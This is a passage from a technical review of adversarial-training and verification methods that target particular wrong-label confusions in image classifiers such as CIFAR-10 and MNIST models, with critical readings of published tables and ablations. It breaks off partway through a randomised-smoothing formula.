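The random comparison should keep the same mix of true classes, because otherwise extra cats alone could explain an improvement on cats. Under the first plan above, the developer would train one network on 364 cats resembling the failures and another on 364 cats chosen at random, with matching numbers of dogs, ships and trucks. Both networks need the same amount of training, and she should repeat each run with different random starting weights.

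The test set must also be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance in the choice of test images. If the share of attacked cats classified as dogs fell from 45% to 40%, 1,000 test cats per network would probably be enough, but 100 would not.

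## Adversarial training that adjusts for the wrong label

Adversarial training makes new attacked images for every batch, so the wrong label of each one is available before the program adjusts the weights. The standard method doesn't use this label, because its loss depends only on the probability of the true class. Some researchers have tried giving more weight to the most common confusions, such as cats with dogs, so that the model learns to distinguish those classes. Others have tried the opposite approach of spreading the wrong labels more evenly, so that no class is especially easy for an attack to produce.

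### Weighting only the true class

The usual baseline is Fair Robust Learning, which Han Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021. It adjusts only for the true class. They found that adversarial training leaves some classes much more fragile than others, so they limited how far apart the classes' error rates may be. When a class exceeds the limit, the method gives its images more weight in the loss (reweighting) or changes how far the attack may move them (remargining).

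Later tests of this method gave conflicting results. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, applied it to a large CIFAR-10 network already adversarially trained with TRADES, which uses the ordinary loss on unaltered images and adds a penalty when the model's output changes under attack. Worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 23.2% to 35.4%, while the average fell from 52.5% to 50.0%. On a second network, trained with a stronger version of TRADES, worst-class accuracy rose only 1.9 points and the average fell 9.7.

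Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, trained a smaller network. The better of two settings of Fair Robust Learning gave a worst-class accuracy of 23.8% under PGD, compared with 18.8% for standard adversarial training and 26.2% for TRADES. They say it raised the average robust error by 1.64 points over standard adversarial training, but their table shows a fall of 1.64 points. Both papers propose rival methods, so neither is a neutral test of Fair Robust Learning.

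Weighting by true class can't change the balance between wrong labels. In the invented table of attacked images of cats, dogs, ships and trucks, doubling the weight of cats doubles the penalty for all 60 errors on cats, whatever the wrong label. The extra weight may also lead the model to label more dogs as cats, and Sun and colleagues found that Fair Robust Learning made the model worse on some of the stronger classes.

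Reweighting may even emphasize the wrong class. Jin and colleagues found that the most fragile class on the training images was not always the most fragile on the test images, and that reweighting could widen this mismatch.

Newer methods still adjust by true class. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) vary the strength of the training attack for data in which some classes are rare. Their analysis covers two classes, where each class has only one possible wrong label, so adjusting by true class also adjusts by label pair. With ten classes, each has nine possible wrong labels, and adjusting by true class doesn't distinguish between them.

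### Extra weight for likely confusions

Hou and colleagues turned their analysis of the gradient into a training method called self-paced adversarial training, or SPAT. It fixes the length of every class's weight vector at 1 and the length of the image's representation at s, so the logit of class j is s · cos θ_j, where θ_j is the angle between the two. The loss for an image of true class i is then

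L = −log [ exp(g s cos θ_i) / (exp(g s cos θ_i) + Σ_{j≠i} exp(g_j s cos θ_j)) ]

with the weights

g = 1 − cos θ_i + β and g_j = cos θ_j + β

The constant β is usually 0.2, and s is 5 for a ResNet-18. The weight is large for a wrong class at a small angle to the image and for the true class at a large angle. The weights change as training changes the angles, hence the name "self-paced".

Suppose the image is a cat and there are three classes:

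| Class | Cosine | Weight | Probability without weights | Probability with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 59% | 47% |
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.7 | 36% | 44% |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5% | 9% |

The weights raise the loss from 0.52 to 0.76, so training adjusts the classifier more for this image. They also raise the probability of "truck". Training pushes each wrong class away in proportion to its probability multiplied by its weight, if the program holds the weights fixed while computing the gradient. The weights therefore increase the push against "dog" from 7 to 12 times as strong as the push against "truck".

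SPAT also replaces most of the TRADES penalty. TRADES measures the change in output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_j log(p_j / p′_j), where p_j is the probability of class j for the unaltered image and p′_j its probability for the attacked one. In this sum, rises and falls partly cancel. SPAT keeps a fifth of that term and adds

Σ_j [p_j log(p_j / p′_j)]²

which counts every change as a cost. Hou and colleagues want the attacked image to keep the same near and distant classes as the original.

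They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and attacked it with ε = 8/255. These are some of the resulting accuracies. MART gives extra weight to images that the model mislabels, and GAIRAT gives extra weight to images near a decision boundary. CW is an attack based on the difference between logits.

| Method | Unaltered | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.4% | 46.7% | 48.6% | 46.9% |
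| TRADES | 82.1% | 51.8% | 50.0% | 47.3% |
| MART | 83.1% | 54.9% | 51.2% | 47.9% |
| GAIRAT | 83.1% | 54.9% | 40.7% | 35.9% |
| SPAT | 84.1% | 58.3% | 50.6% | 48.1% |

SPAT beats TRADES by 6.5 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test. GAIRAT drops even further, so PGD may be an unreliable test of any reweighted loss. The row for standard training is also odd. That model scored 45.7% under a 100-round PGD attack but higher under AutoAttack, which should be at least as hard because it includes a stronger form of PGD.

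On a larger network, SPAT reached 54.9% under AutoAttack, against 53.4% for TRADES, and lost 1.2 points on unaltered images. These TRADES figures come from another paper.

The weights on wrong classes contribute little of this gain. When Hou and colleagues removed them, accuracy under PGD fell from 59.6% to 58.7%. Removing the squared term instead lowered it to 56.1%, and removing both lowered it to 54.6%. The fixed vector lengths matter too, since removing them as well leaves TRADES, at 51.8%. The part of SPAT that singles out likely confusions therefore accounts for about one or two of the nearly eight points gained over TRADES under PGD. There is no such breakdown for AutoAttack.

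The paper opens with a more striking result, that the share of attacked dogs labelled as cats fell from over 40% to 30.6%. But the first figure comes from an ordinary model, which PGD fools on almost every image, so any adversarial training would have reduced it. Crediting SPAT would require the figure for TRADES or standard adversarial training under the same attack. Among the errors on attacked dogs, the share labelled "cat" may even have risen. If the SPAT model labelled half of the attacked dogs correctly, "cat" would account for 61% of the remaining errors, compared with a little over 40% for the ordinary model.

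### Evening out the wrong labels

Sun and colleagues started from two measurements on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. PGD needed more rounds to fool the model on some true classes than on others, and it produced some wrong labels far more often than others. Fragile classes also tended to be common wrong labels. Their method, Balance Adversarial Training, has a term for each problem. It goes as follows:

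1. Attack each training image with PGD for up to ten rounds, and stop as soon as the label changes.
2. Keep two versions of the image, the last one that the model labelled correctly and the first one that it labelled wrongly. These are the boundary examples.
3. Apply the ordinary loss to the last correct version, and penalise any difference between the model's outputs for the unaltered image and for the first wrong version. This is the source-class term.
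4. Penalise the outputs for both boundary examples for departing from equal probabilities for all K classes. This is the target-class term.

Stopping the attack early makes it weaker for fragile classes than for robust ones, so the model doesn't have to learn from cat images that the attack has pushed far past the decision boundary between cats and dogs.

The penalty in step 4 is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution U:

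KL(U‖p) = −log K − (log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K

With four classes, an attacked image of a cat on the boundary might have probabilities of 49% for "cat", 45% for "dog" and 3% for each of the others, which gives a penalty of 0.74. With probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the penalty would be 0.05. A confident correct answer, with 97% for "cat" and 1% for each other class, would have a penalty of 2.08. The term therefore penalizes any confidence near the boundary, not just a leaning towards "dog".

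Sun and colleagues report errors, given here as accuracies. All are for CIFAR-10 under 20 rounds of PGD:

| Method | Unaltered, average | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.6% | 47.1% | 18.8% |
| TRADES, weak penalty | 87.2% | 48.3% | 20.3% |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 84.2% | 52.6% | 26.2% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 84.9% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
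| Balance Adversarial Training | 87.1% | 55.5% | 29.7% |

The method beats the stronger version of TRADES in every column. The class-by-class results improved most for birds, cats and deer. In one of the corrected mistakes, a classifier trained the standard way had confused a bird against a blue background with an airplane.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, isolates the target-class term:

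| Target-class term applied to | Unaltered, average | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 85.0% | 52.1% | 26.1% |
| Last correct version | 83.3% | 53.9% | 25.5% |
| First wrong version | 82.5% | 56.3% | 29.7% |
| Both | 87.1% | 55.5% | 29.7% |

The term raises worst-class accuracy by 3.6 points, and the first wrong version alone is enough to produce that gain. (The 52.1% may be a misprint for 53.1%, since the two errors that should add up to it do not.) On unaltered images, each half of the term lowers accuracy, but the two halves together raise it by two points, which is hard to explain. Repeated runs would show whether this is due to chance. The uniform term also depends on the boundary examples. When the researchers used unaltered and fully attacked images in the source-class term instead, worst-class accuracy dropped to 22.3%.

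In another experiment, some classes were removed from the training set before standard adversarial training. Without birds, cats, deer and dogs, the lowest robust accuracy among the remaining classes was 50.7%. Without automobiles, frogs, ships and trucks, it was 19.5%, barely above the original 18.8%. The most fragile class probably improved so little because the classes most like it were still there. This supports the view that fragility depends on particular pairs of labels, which weighting by true class doesn't take into account.

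Spreading errors evenly across the wrong labels can make them more harmful. Suppose again that confusing an animal with a vehicle is ten times as harmful as confusing two animals, which counts as one unit of harm. The 60 errors on cats in the invented table then add up to 195 units, with 45 from the 45 cats labelled as dogs and 150 from the 15 labelled as ships or trucks. If training only changed the split to 20 errors each for dog, ship and truck, the total would rise to 420. Robust accuracy, the worst class and the other accuracies above would all stay the same.

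### Flatter attacks in FERD

*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) changes the attack instead of penalising the model. It is a method for data-free robustness distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a large robust "teacher". The teacher's training photographs are no longer available, so a third network generates artificial ones.

The method, FERD, has one part that depends on the true class and two that concern wrong labels. The first makes the generator produce more images of fragile classes. The second discourages images whose easily disturbed features point to only a few classes. The third builds the attacked images. Ordinary PGD would maximise the difference between the teacher's outputs for the original image x and the altered image x′. FERD maximises

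KL(f(x)‖f(x′)) − γ KL(U‖f(x′))

where f is the teacher's output. The subtraction draws the output towards equal probabilities for all classes, so the attack moves the image away from its true class without concentrating on one wrong class. Li and colleagues call the results uniform-target examples. However, the formula doesn't assign targets. It flattens the output of each image separately, and every attacked cat could still have "dog" as its likeliest wrong label, only by a smaller margin.

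The gains in worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the best earlier data-free method for each attack, depend heavily on the student. FGSM is the single-step gradient attack:

| Attack | MobileNet-V2, before and after | Gain (points) | ResNet-18, before and after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35.7%, 50.8% | 15.1 | 43.8%, 46.9% | 3.1 |
| PGD-20 | 34.0%, 36.7% | 2.7 | 37.0%, 38.6% | 1.6 |
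| CW | 28.5%, 31.9% | 3.4 | 28.9%, 30.5% | 1.6 |
| AutoAttack | 13.7%, 20.1% | 6.4 | 18.5%, 19.6% | 1.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 15.1 points was measured under the weakest attack, on the student model that improved more. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 gained 1.1 points, or 11 of the 1,000 test images in a class.

Li and colleagues also tested the ResNet-18 against PGD with parts of the method removed. Worst-class accuracy fell from 38.6% to 37.4% without the uniform-target attack, to 36.2% without both wrong-label parts, and to 34.6% without the extra images of fragile classes. In this experiment, the extra images, which adjust for the true class, helped the worst class more than the two wrong-label parts combined. The wrong-label parts helped average accuracy more, which fell by 1.6 points without them and by 0.7 points without the extra images.

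Values of the constant γ from 0.1 to 0.5 helped, but at 0.7 or 0.9 the flattening weakened the attack, and the student became less robust overall.

### A penalty on the whole confusion matrix

Jin and colleagues use every label pair at once. They write the confusion matrix under attack with each true class as a column, divide each entry by the number of images in its true class, and set the diagonal to zero. Each column then sums to the error rate of its class, and the largest sum is the worst-class error. Their method penalises a related number, the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector of K numbers.

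The norm limits the worst-class error. Multiplying the matrix by a list with a 1 for cats and zeros elsewhere picks out the cat column, so the length of that column is at most the norm. The sum of K non-negative numbers is at most √K times their length. Therefore

worst-class error ≤ √K × spectral norm

The factor is 3.2 for 10 classes and 32 for 1,000. Since one entry in each column is zero, a factor of √(K − 1) is also enough. This lowers the factor to exactly 3 for 10 classes and barely changes it for 1,000.

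The paper's bound is consistent with this. It multiplies the norm measured on the attacked training images by a constant ν, which is at most √K, and adds a term that depends on the network's weights and the number of training images. Jin and colleagues generated a million random matrices with ten classes and found that ν was never above 1.16. They conclude that the norm follows the worst-class error closely.

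Random matrices are an easy test because their errors are spread over all the classes, while real tables have a few large cells. The invented table of cats, dogs, ships and trucks has a norm of 0.48 and a worst-class error of 0.60, so the error is 1.25 times the norm with only four classes. This ratio is largest when a single class has errors and they fall evenly on all the wrong labels. With ten classes and an error rate of 60% for that class, the norm would be only 0.20, compared with 0.60 if all the errors went to one wrong label. A program can therefore lower the norm by spreading errors, without correcting any. In the invented table, splitting the 60 errors on cats evenly among the wrong labels would reduce the norm from 0.48 to 0.45.

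Training can't optimize the norm directly, because each image either counts as an error or doesn't, and small changes to the classifier's weights usually don't change the counts. Instead, once per pass through the data, Jin and colleagues compute for each cell how much the norm would change if that cell grew slightly. During the pass, they multiply the loss of the images in each cell by that cell's number.

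For the invented table, the weight is 0.81 for cat → dog, 0.32 for cat → truck and only 0.07 for dog → cat, even though dog → cat has 38 errors and cat → truck has 10. This is because each weight is the product of one number for the true class and one for the wrong label, and the number for cats is by far the largest. The method therefore prioritizes the most common confusion, as SPAT does, but in only one direction, and it gives extra weight to every other error on the same true class.

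The regulariser did well on CIFAR-10. These are accuracies under AutoAttack. The first two rows of results are for networks that had already had adversarial training and then received two more passes with the penalty:

| Network | Average, before and after | Worst class, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 52.5%, 53.5% | 23.2%, 36.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16, with a million generated images | 63.3%, 62.7% | 35.1%, 39.3% |
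| ResNet-18, trained from scratch (TRADES, then the penalty) | 49.1%, 49.7% | 20.7%, 34.9% |

In the last row, "before" and "after" are two separate networks, one trained with TRADES alone and one with the penalty as well. FAAL, the best method in that comparison that doesn't use wrong labels, reached 33.7% on the worst class, so most of the gain is available from true classes alone. On the first network, FAAL reached 35.4% on the worst class and the penalty reached 36.3%, with average accuracies of 52.5% and 53.5%. In Jin and colleagues' table of errors for a WideResNet trained with the penalty, the errors are more evenly spread than with TRADES.

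The effect depends on the strength of the penalty. At strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, worst-class accuracy was 21.5%, 24.4%, 33.8% and 30.1%. The jump of more than nine points between 0.2 and 0.3 suggests that the result is sensitive to the strength, and the researchers chose 0.3 from these same test scores. For no penalty, the table lists 12.9%, which is their score for standard adversarial training. But they say the method builds on TRADES, which scored 20.7%, so the penalty probably added about 13 points rather than 21.

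The proof also covers only plain layered networks and attacks limited by straight-line distance, while most of the tests use residual networks and attacks limited by L∞ distance. The theoretical bound is therefore best read as a reason to try the penalty. Training time is moderate, at 997 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 664 for TRADES and 921 for FAAL.

### Soft labels and similar classes

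A soft label gives some probability to wrong classes, for example 80% to "cat" and 20% spread over the other classes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, found that the share given to wrong classes, called the smoothing, affects which classes are fragile. They first set the smoothing to 20% for every CIFAR-10 class, then reduced it to 5% for the fragile classes and raised it to 35% for the robust ones. Under PGD, a ResNet-18's accuracy on its two weakest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while its average accuracy rose only from 52.1% to 52.4%.

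That experiment spread the smoothing equally over all wrong classes, so a cat's label gave as much probability to "truck" as to "dog". The full method takes its soft labels from a robust teacher network, whose outputs distinguish between wrong classes. It then sharpens the labels of classes on which the student makes many errors, by lowering a setting called the temperature. If the teacher gives a cat 70% "cat", 20% "dog" and 5% for each of two other classes, halving the temperature changes this to about 92%, 7% and less than 1% each. The student therefore gets less information about likely confusions for the classes it confuses most. The size of the adjustment depends on the student's error on the true class, and the wrong labels affect training only through the teacher's outputs.

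Zhao and colleagues describe another method, DAFA, that makes more use of similarity between classes. It sets a loss weight and an attack strength for each class to shift robustness between similar classes. That could make the classifier more robust on cats and less robust on dogs without affecting trucks, which is closer to an adjustment by label pair.

Extra labels can also be unrelated to wrong classes. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, added labels for image transformations while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The error rate under a 40-round PGD attack fell from 70.3% to 32.7%, but the standard deviation across classes barely changed, from 15.8 points to 15.3. The resulting model was nearly as accurate under attack (67.3%) as without one (73.3%), which is unusual. The extra labels may have hindered the attack, and Amerehi and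 Healy did not run AutoAttack or a similar test.

### Do the two approaches conflict?

Concentrating on common confusions can also even out the wrong labels. SPAT gives "dog" more weight on a cat image because "dog" is too close. Its stated ideal is a cosine of zero for every wrong class, which would make all wrong labels equally likely. The spectral penalty explicitly combines the two ideas, since it weights the most common errors most heavily and tends to leave a more even table of errors.

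The methods conflict in how they treat the attacked image. For example, a classifier might give an unaltered image of a cat probabilities of 70% for "cat", 20% for "dog" and 5% each for "ship" and "truck". SPAT's squared term is zero when the attacked version has the same four probabilities, with "dog" four times as likely as "truck". The uniform term of Balance Adversarial Training is zero when all four are 25%. A developer who used both terms would be training the same output toward two different targets. Dropping the squared term would lose much of SPAT's gain, because that term contributes more of it than the weights do. None of these experiments combines the two approaches. A trial could start with SPAT's weights and FERD's flatter attacks, which do not oppose each other so directly.

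As for overall accuracy, the methods that use wrong labels cost little or nothing in their own papers. The table shows changes on CIFAR-10 in percentage points:

| Method | Compared with | Unaltered, average | Under attack, average | Worst class | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Robust Learning | TRADES | not given | −2.5 | +12.2 | AutoAttack |
| SPAT | TRADES | +2.0 | +0.8 | not given | AutoAttack |
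| Balance Adversarial Training | TRADES | +2.9 | +2.9 | +3.5 | PGD-20 |
| FERD, ResNet-18 | Best data-free method | +5.4 | +3.0 | +1.1 | AutoAttack |
| Spectral penalty, from scratch | TRADES | +0.3 | +0.7 | +14.2 | AutoAttack |

The drawbacks appear when the starting model is stronger. On the network trained with the stronger version of TRADES, the spectral penalty raised the worst class from 25.8% to 37.6% but lowered the average from 56.2% to 54.5%. The figures for Balance Adversarial Training come from PGD attacks, which may overstate its robustness because the uniform term flattens the model's outputs.

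The evidence gets thinner as the number of classes grows. Hou and colleagues tested SPAT only on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. The other three methods have results on larger sets:

| Method and attack | Data | Average, before and after | Weakest classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance Adversarial Training, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100 | 27.1%, 29.1% | 3%, 6% |
| FERD with ResNet-18, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 | 18.3%, 22.3% | 1.7%, 4.4% |
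| Spectral penalty, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 | 23.6%, 24.9% | 1%, 4% |
| Spectral penalty, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet | 31.3%, 31.1% | 0%, 4% |

The last column covers the single worst class, except for FERD, where it covers the weakest tenth of the classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a rise from 3% to 6% is three images. Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, has 50 per class, so 4% is two images. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The averages are more reliable, and they mostly rose.

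The method may work less well with many classes. A uniform target over 100 classes gives each one 1%, so the term penalises the classifier if it rates an attacked maple tree as more like an oak than a bus. With 1,000 classes, the factor of 32 makes the spectral bound very loose, because a norm of 0.02 would still allow a worst-class error of 60%. Most of the weight could also go to one group of very similar classes, such as dog breeds, leaving little for the rest, as happened with dog → cat in the small example. Jin and colleagues tried the penalty on ImageNet, but with ordinary training and no attacks. Accuracy on the hardest classes rose from 59.4% to 62.3%, accuracy on the easiest fell from 93.1% to 91.5%, and the average stayed at 77.8%.

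None of these methods lets a developer choose a wrong-label group to shrink. SPAT's weights come from the angles, the uniform terms treat all wrong classes alike, and the spectral weights come from the matrix. The spectral method would be the easiest to adapt, since it already has a separate weight for every label pair. A developer worried that her model will label animals as trucks could multiply those weights by the seriousness of each error, as she would when dividing a budget for new photographs. She would then have to compare the full table with one from TRADES under the same attack, because animals no longer labelled "truck" might be labelled "ship" instead.

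## Proofs and attacks aimed at one chosen wrong label

The developer can also use a wrong-label group to choose which robustness check to run next. If many attacked animals end up with the label "truck", she can attack all her animal photographs again with "truck" as the target. For the photographs on which that attack fails, she can try to prove that no permitted change produces the label. Both steps concern a single wrong label, so they take far less work than checking every label.

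### Robustness against one label

A model is robust against label j on a given image if no altered version within the bound gets the label j. The model is fully robust on that image if this holds for all K − 1 wrong labels. With the classes cat, dog, ship and truck, the model has to pass three checks on a photograph of a cat, one for each wrong label.

*Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter definition, under which the chosen wrong label j must always score below the label that the model gave the unaltered image. Suppose an attack changes the scores of a cat image to 1.0 for "cat", 1.2 for "truck" and 1.5 for "dog". The model now labels the image "dog" rather than "truck", but the input still breaks the stricter rule for "truck" because "truck" outscores "cat". The two definitions agree on full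 robustness, which covers every wrong label, because the model's label changes as soon as any other class outscores the original one.

Verification programs often use the stricter rule because it compares only two scores. If the program produces a counterexample for "truck", the developer still has to run the classifier on it and check that the label is "truck" before adding it to that group.

### A failed attack and a proof

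A successful attack shows that some permitted change to an image produces the chosen wrong label, but a failed attack doesn't show that none does, since more rounds or a different loss might have worked. Ruling out every permitted change requires a proof, which is hard to obtain. Most networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and exact verification of these networks is NP-complete. In practice, the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of units.

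Many verifiers therefore calculate a range for each score that is certain to contain it but may be too wide. In a small example from Wan and colleagues, an input x lies between 1 and 3, and an input y between 2 and 4. One unit computes 2x + y, which lies between 4 and 10, and a second computes x + 2y, which lies between 5 and 11. The output is the second unit's value minus the first's. This equals y − x, which lies between −1 and 3, but treating the two units' ranges as independent gives a range of −5 to 7.

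Suppose the network then adds 2 to get the lead of "cat" over "truck". The loose calculation gives a range from −3 to 9, so "truck" might still win. The exact calculation gives a range from 1 to 5, which proves that "truck" can't win. Keeping track of x and y in this way is called symbolic interval propagation. In a deep network, this method has to approximate some of the ReLUs, so the ranges widen again.

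An image can fail, pass or remain undecided. If a developer runs an attack on 100 cat images to get them labelled "truck", it might succeed on 18, and a verifier might then prove that no allowed change would get 70 of the others labelled "truck". The remaining 12 are undecided, so between 18 and 30 of the images can be changed to get that label. The invented confusion matrix has only 10 cats in the "truck" column. Its untargeted attack got most of the mislabelled cats labelled "dog", and the matrix doesn't show which of these could also have been labelled "truck".

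### Which label to check first

Wan and colleagues' method adds three steps before running an existing verifier:

1. Calculate a range for the score of every class over all permitted changes.
2. Discard each wrong label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of the original label.
3. Sort the remaining labels by their highest possible scores.
4. Run the verifier on one label at a time, and stop at the first real counterexample.

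The order of the labels can save time only on images where the model isn't robust, because the verifier can stop at the first counterexample. If the model is robust on an image, the verifier must check every label left after step 2. It must also go on to the next label whenever it can't decide about one.

The researchers tested three verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images. These are some of the results for MipVerify, which gives exact answers. The bounds are presumably on the 0–255 brightness scale, and the new times include the sorting.

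| Hidden layers × units | ε | Original time | New time | Speed-up | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 1 | 84 s | 2.3 s | 36 times | 96 |
| 2 × 24 | 5 | 527 s | 348 s | 1.5 times | 85 |
| 2 × 24 | 11 | 1,218 s | 1,211 s | 1.01 times | 19 |
| 2 × 100 | 1 | 1,034 s | 62 s | 17 times | 98 |
| 2 × 100 | 5 | 8,302 s | 7,637 s | 1.1 times | 93 |
| 5 × 100 | 1 | 3,803 s | 2,743 s | 1.4 times | 99 |

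The paper's headline speed-up of 36 times is its best result in any setting. The order of the labels can hardly explain it, because the network was robust on 96 of the images, where discarding labels helps but ordering them doesn't. At larger bounds more images fail, which gives the order more chances to save time, yet the speed-up almost disappears. The experiments don't separate the two effects, but this pattern suggests that most of the benefit comes from step 2.

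The other two verifiers use approximations and were sometimes slower with the new method, by up to 24% for Neurify. Wan and colleagues suggest that checking labels separately repeats work that a joint check would share. Neurify did prove more images robust in some settings, such as 49 instead of 44 on the smallest network at ε = 7, because it stops after a fixed number of refinements and the new order made better use of them.

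Neurify on its own also counted an image as robust if the network always gave it the same wrong label. At ε = 1, it reported 100 robust images for a network that labelled only 98 correctly. A developer can avoid this by removing the images the network already mislabels before counting proofs.

Someone who cares only about the wrong label "truck" can skip the sorting and run one check per image, instead of nine on CIFAR-10 or 999 on ImageNet. But the verifiers in this study had trouble with networks of a few hundred units, and both versions of MipVerify timed out on the largest network at every bound above 1.

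### Regions that are safe against some labels

A proof about one photograph doesn't cover the next one. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, tried to prove things about whole regions of similar inputs. They give the example of a car that may mistake a green traffic light for a yellow one but must never mistake it for a red one. DeepSafe works as follows:

1. Group nearby inputs into clusters. Split any cluster that contains several true labels, and repeat until each cluster has only one.
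2. Draw a region around the centre of each cluster, with the average distance from the centre as its radius, and choose the regions where the inputs are densest.
3. For each wrong label, ask a solver called Reluplex whether any point in the region gives that label a score at least as high as the cluster's own label. Start with the wrong label that scores highest at the centre.

If no such point exists, the region is safe against that label. The clusters depend on true labels, and the wrong labels matter only in step 3. The method assumes that everything in a region really belongs to the same class, so a person has to check the counterexamples.

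One test used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and chooses one of five instructions, such as "strong left". From about 7,100 clusters with more than one input, the researchers checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each:

| Result | Regions |
|---|---|
| Safe against all four wrong labels | 18 |
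| Safe against some wrong labels, no answer for the others | 9 |
| No answer for any label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These add up to 36, and the paper does not account for the other four. In the nine partly safe regions, the solver ran out of time on the remaining labels, so those regions may be safe against them too. After the network's developers narrowed down which counterexamples would be realistic, the solver still found some in four of the six regions. Experts on the system confirmed that these were errors but considered them minor borderline cases.

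The proofs cover only part of each region. The clusters are based on straight-line distance, which Reluplex can't handle, so the solver used the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate instead. With the same radius, that measure defines a smaller shape inside the original ball, with only about 5% of the ball's volume in five dimensions.

On MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest regions. In eight, the solver found counterexamples for all nine wrong labels. In the other two, it found them for every wrong label except the one that scored lowest at the region's centre, but the paper doesn't report whether the solver proved that label impossible or ran out of time. A counterexample for a wrong label only has to score that label above the true one, not above all the others, so the classifier may not assign nine different labels to the nine counterexamples.

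### When one mistake matters far more than the rest

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, use a cost matrix to record which mistakes matter, with one entry for each label pair. An entry of zero means the developer doesn't mind that mistake. They then count the images for which they can't rule out a mistake with a nonzero entry.

For traffic lights, suppose that mistaking red for green costs 100 and each of the other five mistakes costs 1. A developer has 100 photographs of each colour and compares two models:

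| Label pair | Cost | Model A, images without a proof | Model B, images without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red → green | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Each of the other five pairs | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Total without a proof | | 34 | 61 |
| Total cost | | 430 | 160 |

Model B has nearly twice as many missing proofs as Model A, but less than half the total cost. B is better whenever red → green costs more than 10 times as much as the others, so the choice doesn't depend on the exact figure of 100. Below 10 times, A is better.

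To train such a model, Zhang and Evans calculate a guaranteed lead J_j for each image and wrong label. This is a lower limit on how far the true label stays ahead of j under any permitted change. For an image of true class i, they add this penalty to the ordinary loss:

α log(1 + Σ_j C_ij exp(−J_j))

C_ij is the cost of labelling class i as j, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a red light has a guaranteed lead of −1 over both "green" and "yellow". Raising the lead over "green" to zero lowers the logarithm by 0.98, while doing the same for "yellow" lowers it by only 0.006. Training is therefore directed almost entirely at preventing red lights from being labelled "green".

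The table gives the share of images for which the method could not rule out a costly label. The comparison model learned to resist all wrong labels equally. The L∞ bound was 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Data | Costly mistakes | Equal training | Cost-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 → 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| MNIST | Any other digit → 1 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
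| MNIST | Any other digit → 8 | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | The ten weakest pairs | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog → bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any other class → deer | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any animal → any vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% |

The rows for "1", "8" and "deer" are the closest match to wrong-label groups, because each covers every image that could receive one particular label. For "1", the number of images without a proof fell from 198 to 12. The method helped less when the developer cared about many difficult pairs at once. Zhang and Evans expected this, because training against all mistakes equally uses much of a network's capacity on mistakes that don't matter, and less of that capacity can be freed up when many mistakes do matter.

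Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10, where the error rate fell from 31.8% to between 24.8% and 31.6%, depending on the task. Some of the improvement may have come from training the new models on unaltered images as well, since the comparison model trained only on worst-case loss. The table also omits the pairs with zero cost. Training doesn't penalise failures on those pairs, so a developer would need to check whether such failures have become more common.

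The costs can take any value. Zhang and Evans consider a forger who alters digits on a cheque, and set the cost of changing a digit to a larger one at the square of the difference, so 1 → 9 costs 64 and 4 → 9 costs 25. The average cost per image fell from 2.245 to 0.947. This average can overstate the harm because it adds up the costs of all the labels that the proof can't rule out, although an altered digit gets only one label at a time.

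The networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 bound was a quarter of the usual 8/255. Zhang and Evans say their technique is limited to toy models.

### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most common label becomes the answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, whose final version appeared in 2025, adapted this method to single label pairs. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives a share p_i of the copies the correct label i and a share p_j the wrong label j, then j cannot win within a straight-line distance of

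r_j = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_i) − Φ⁻¹(p_j))

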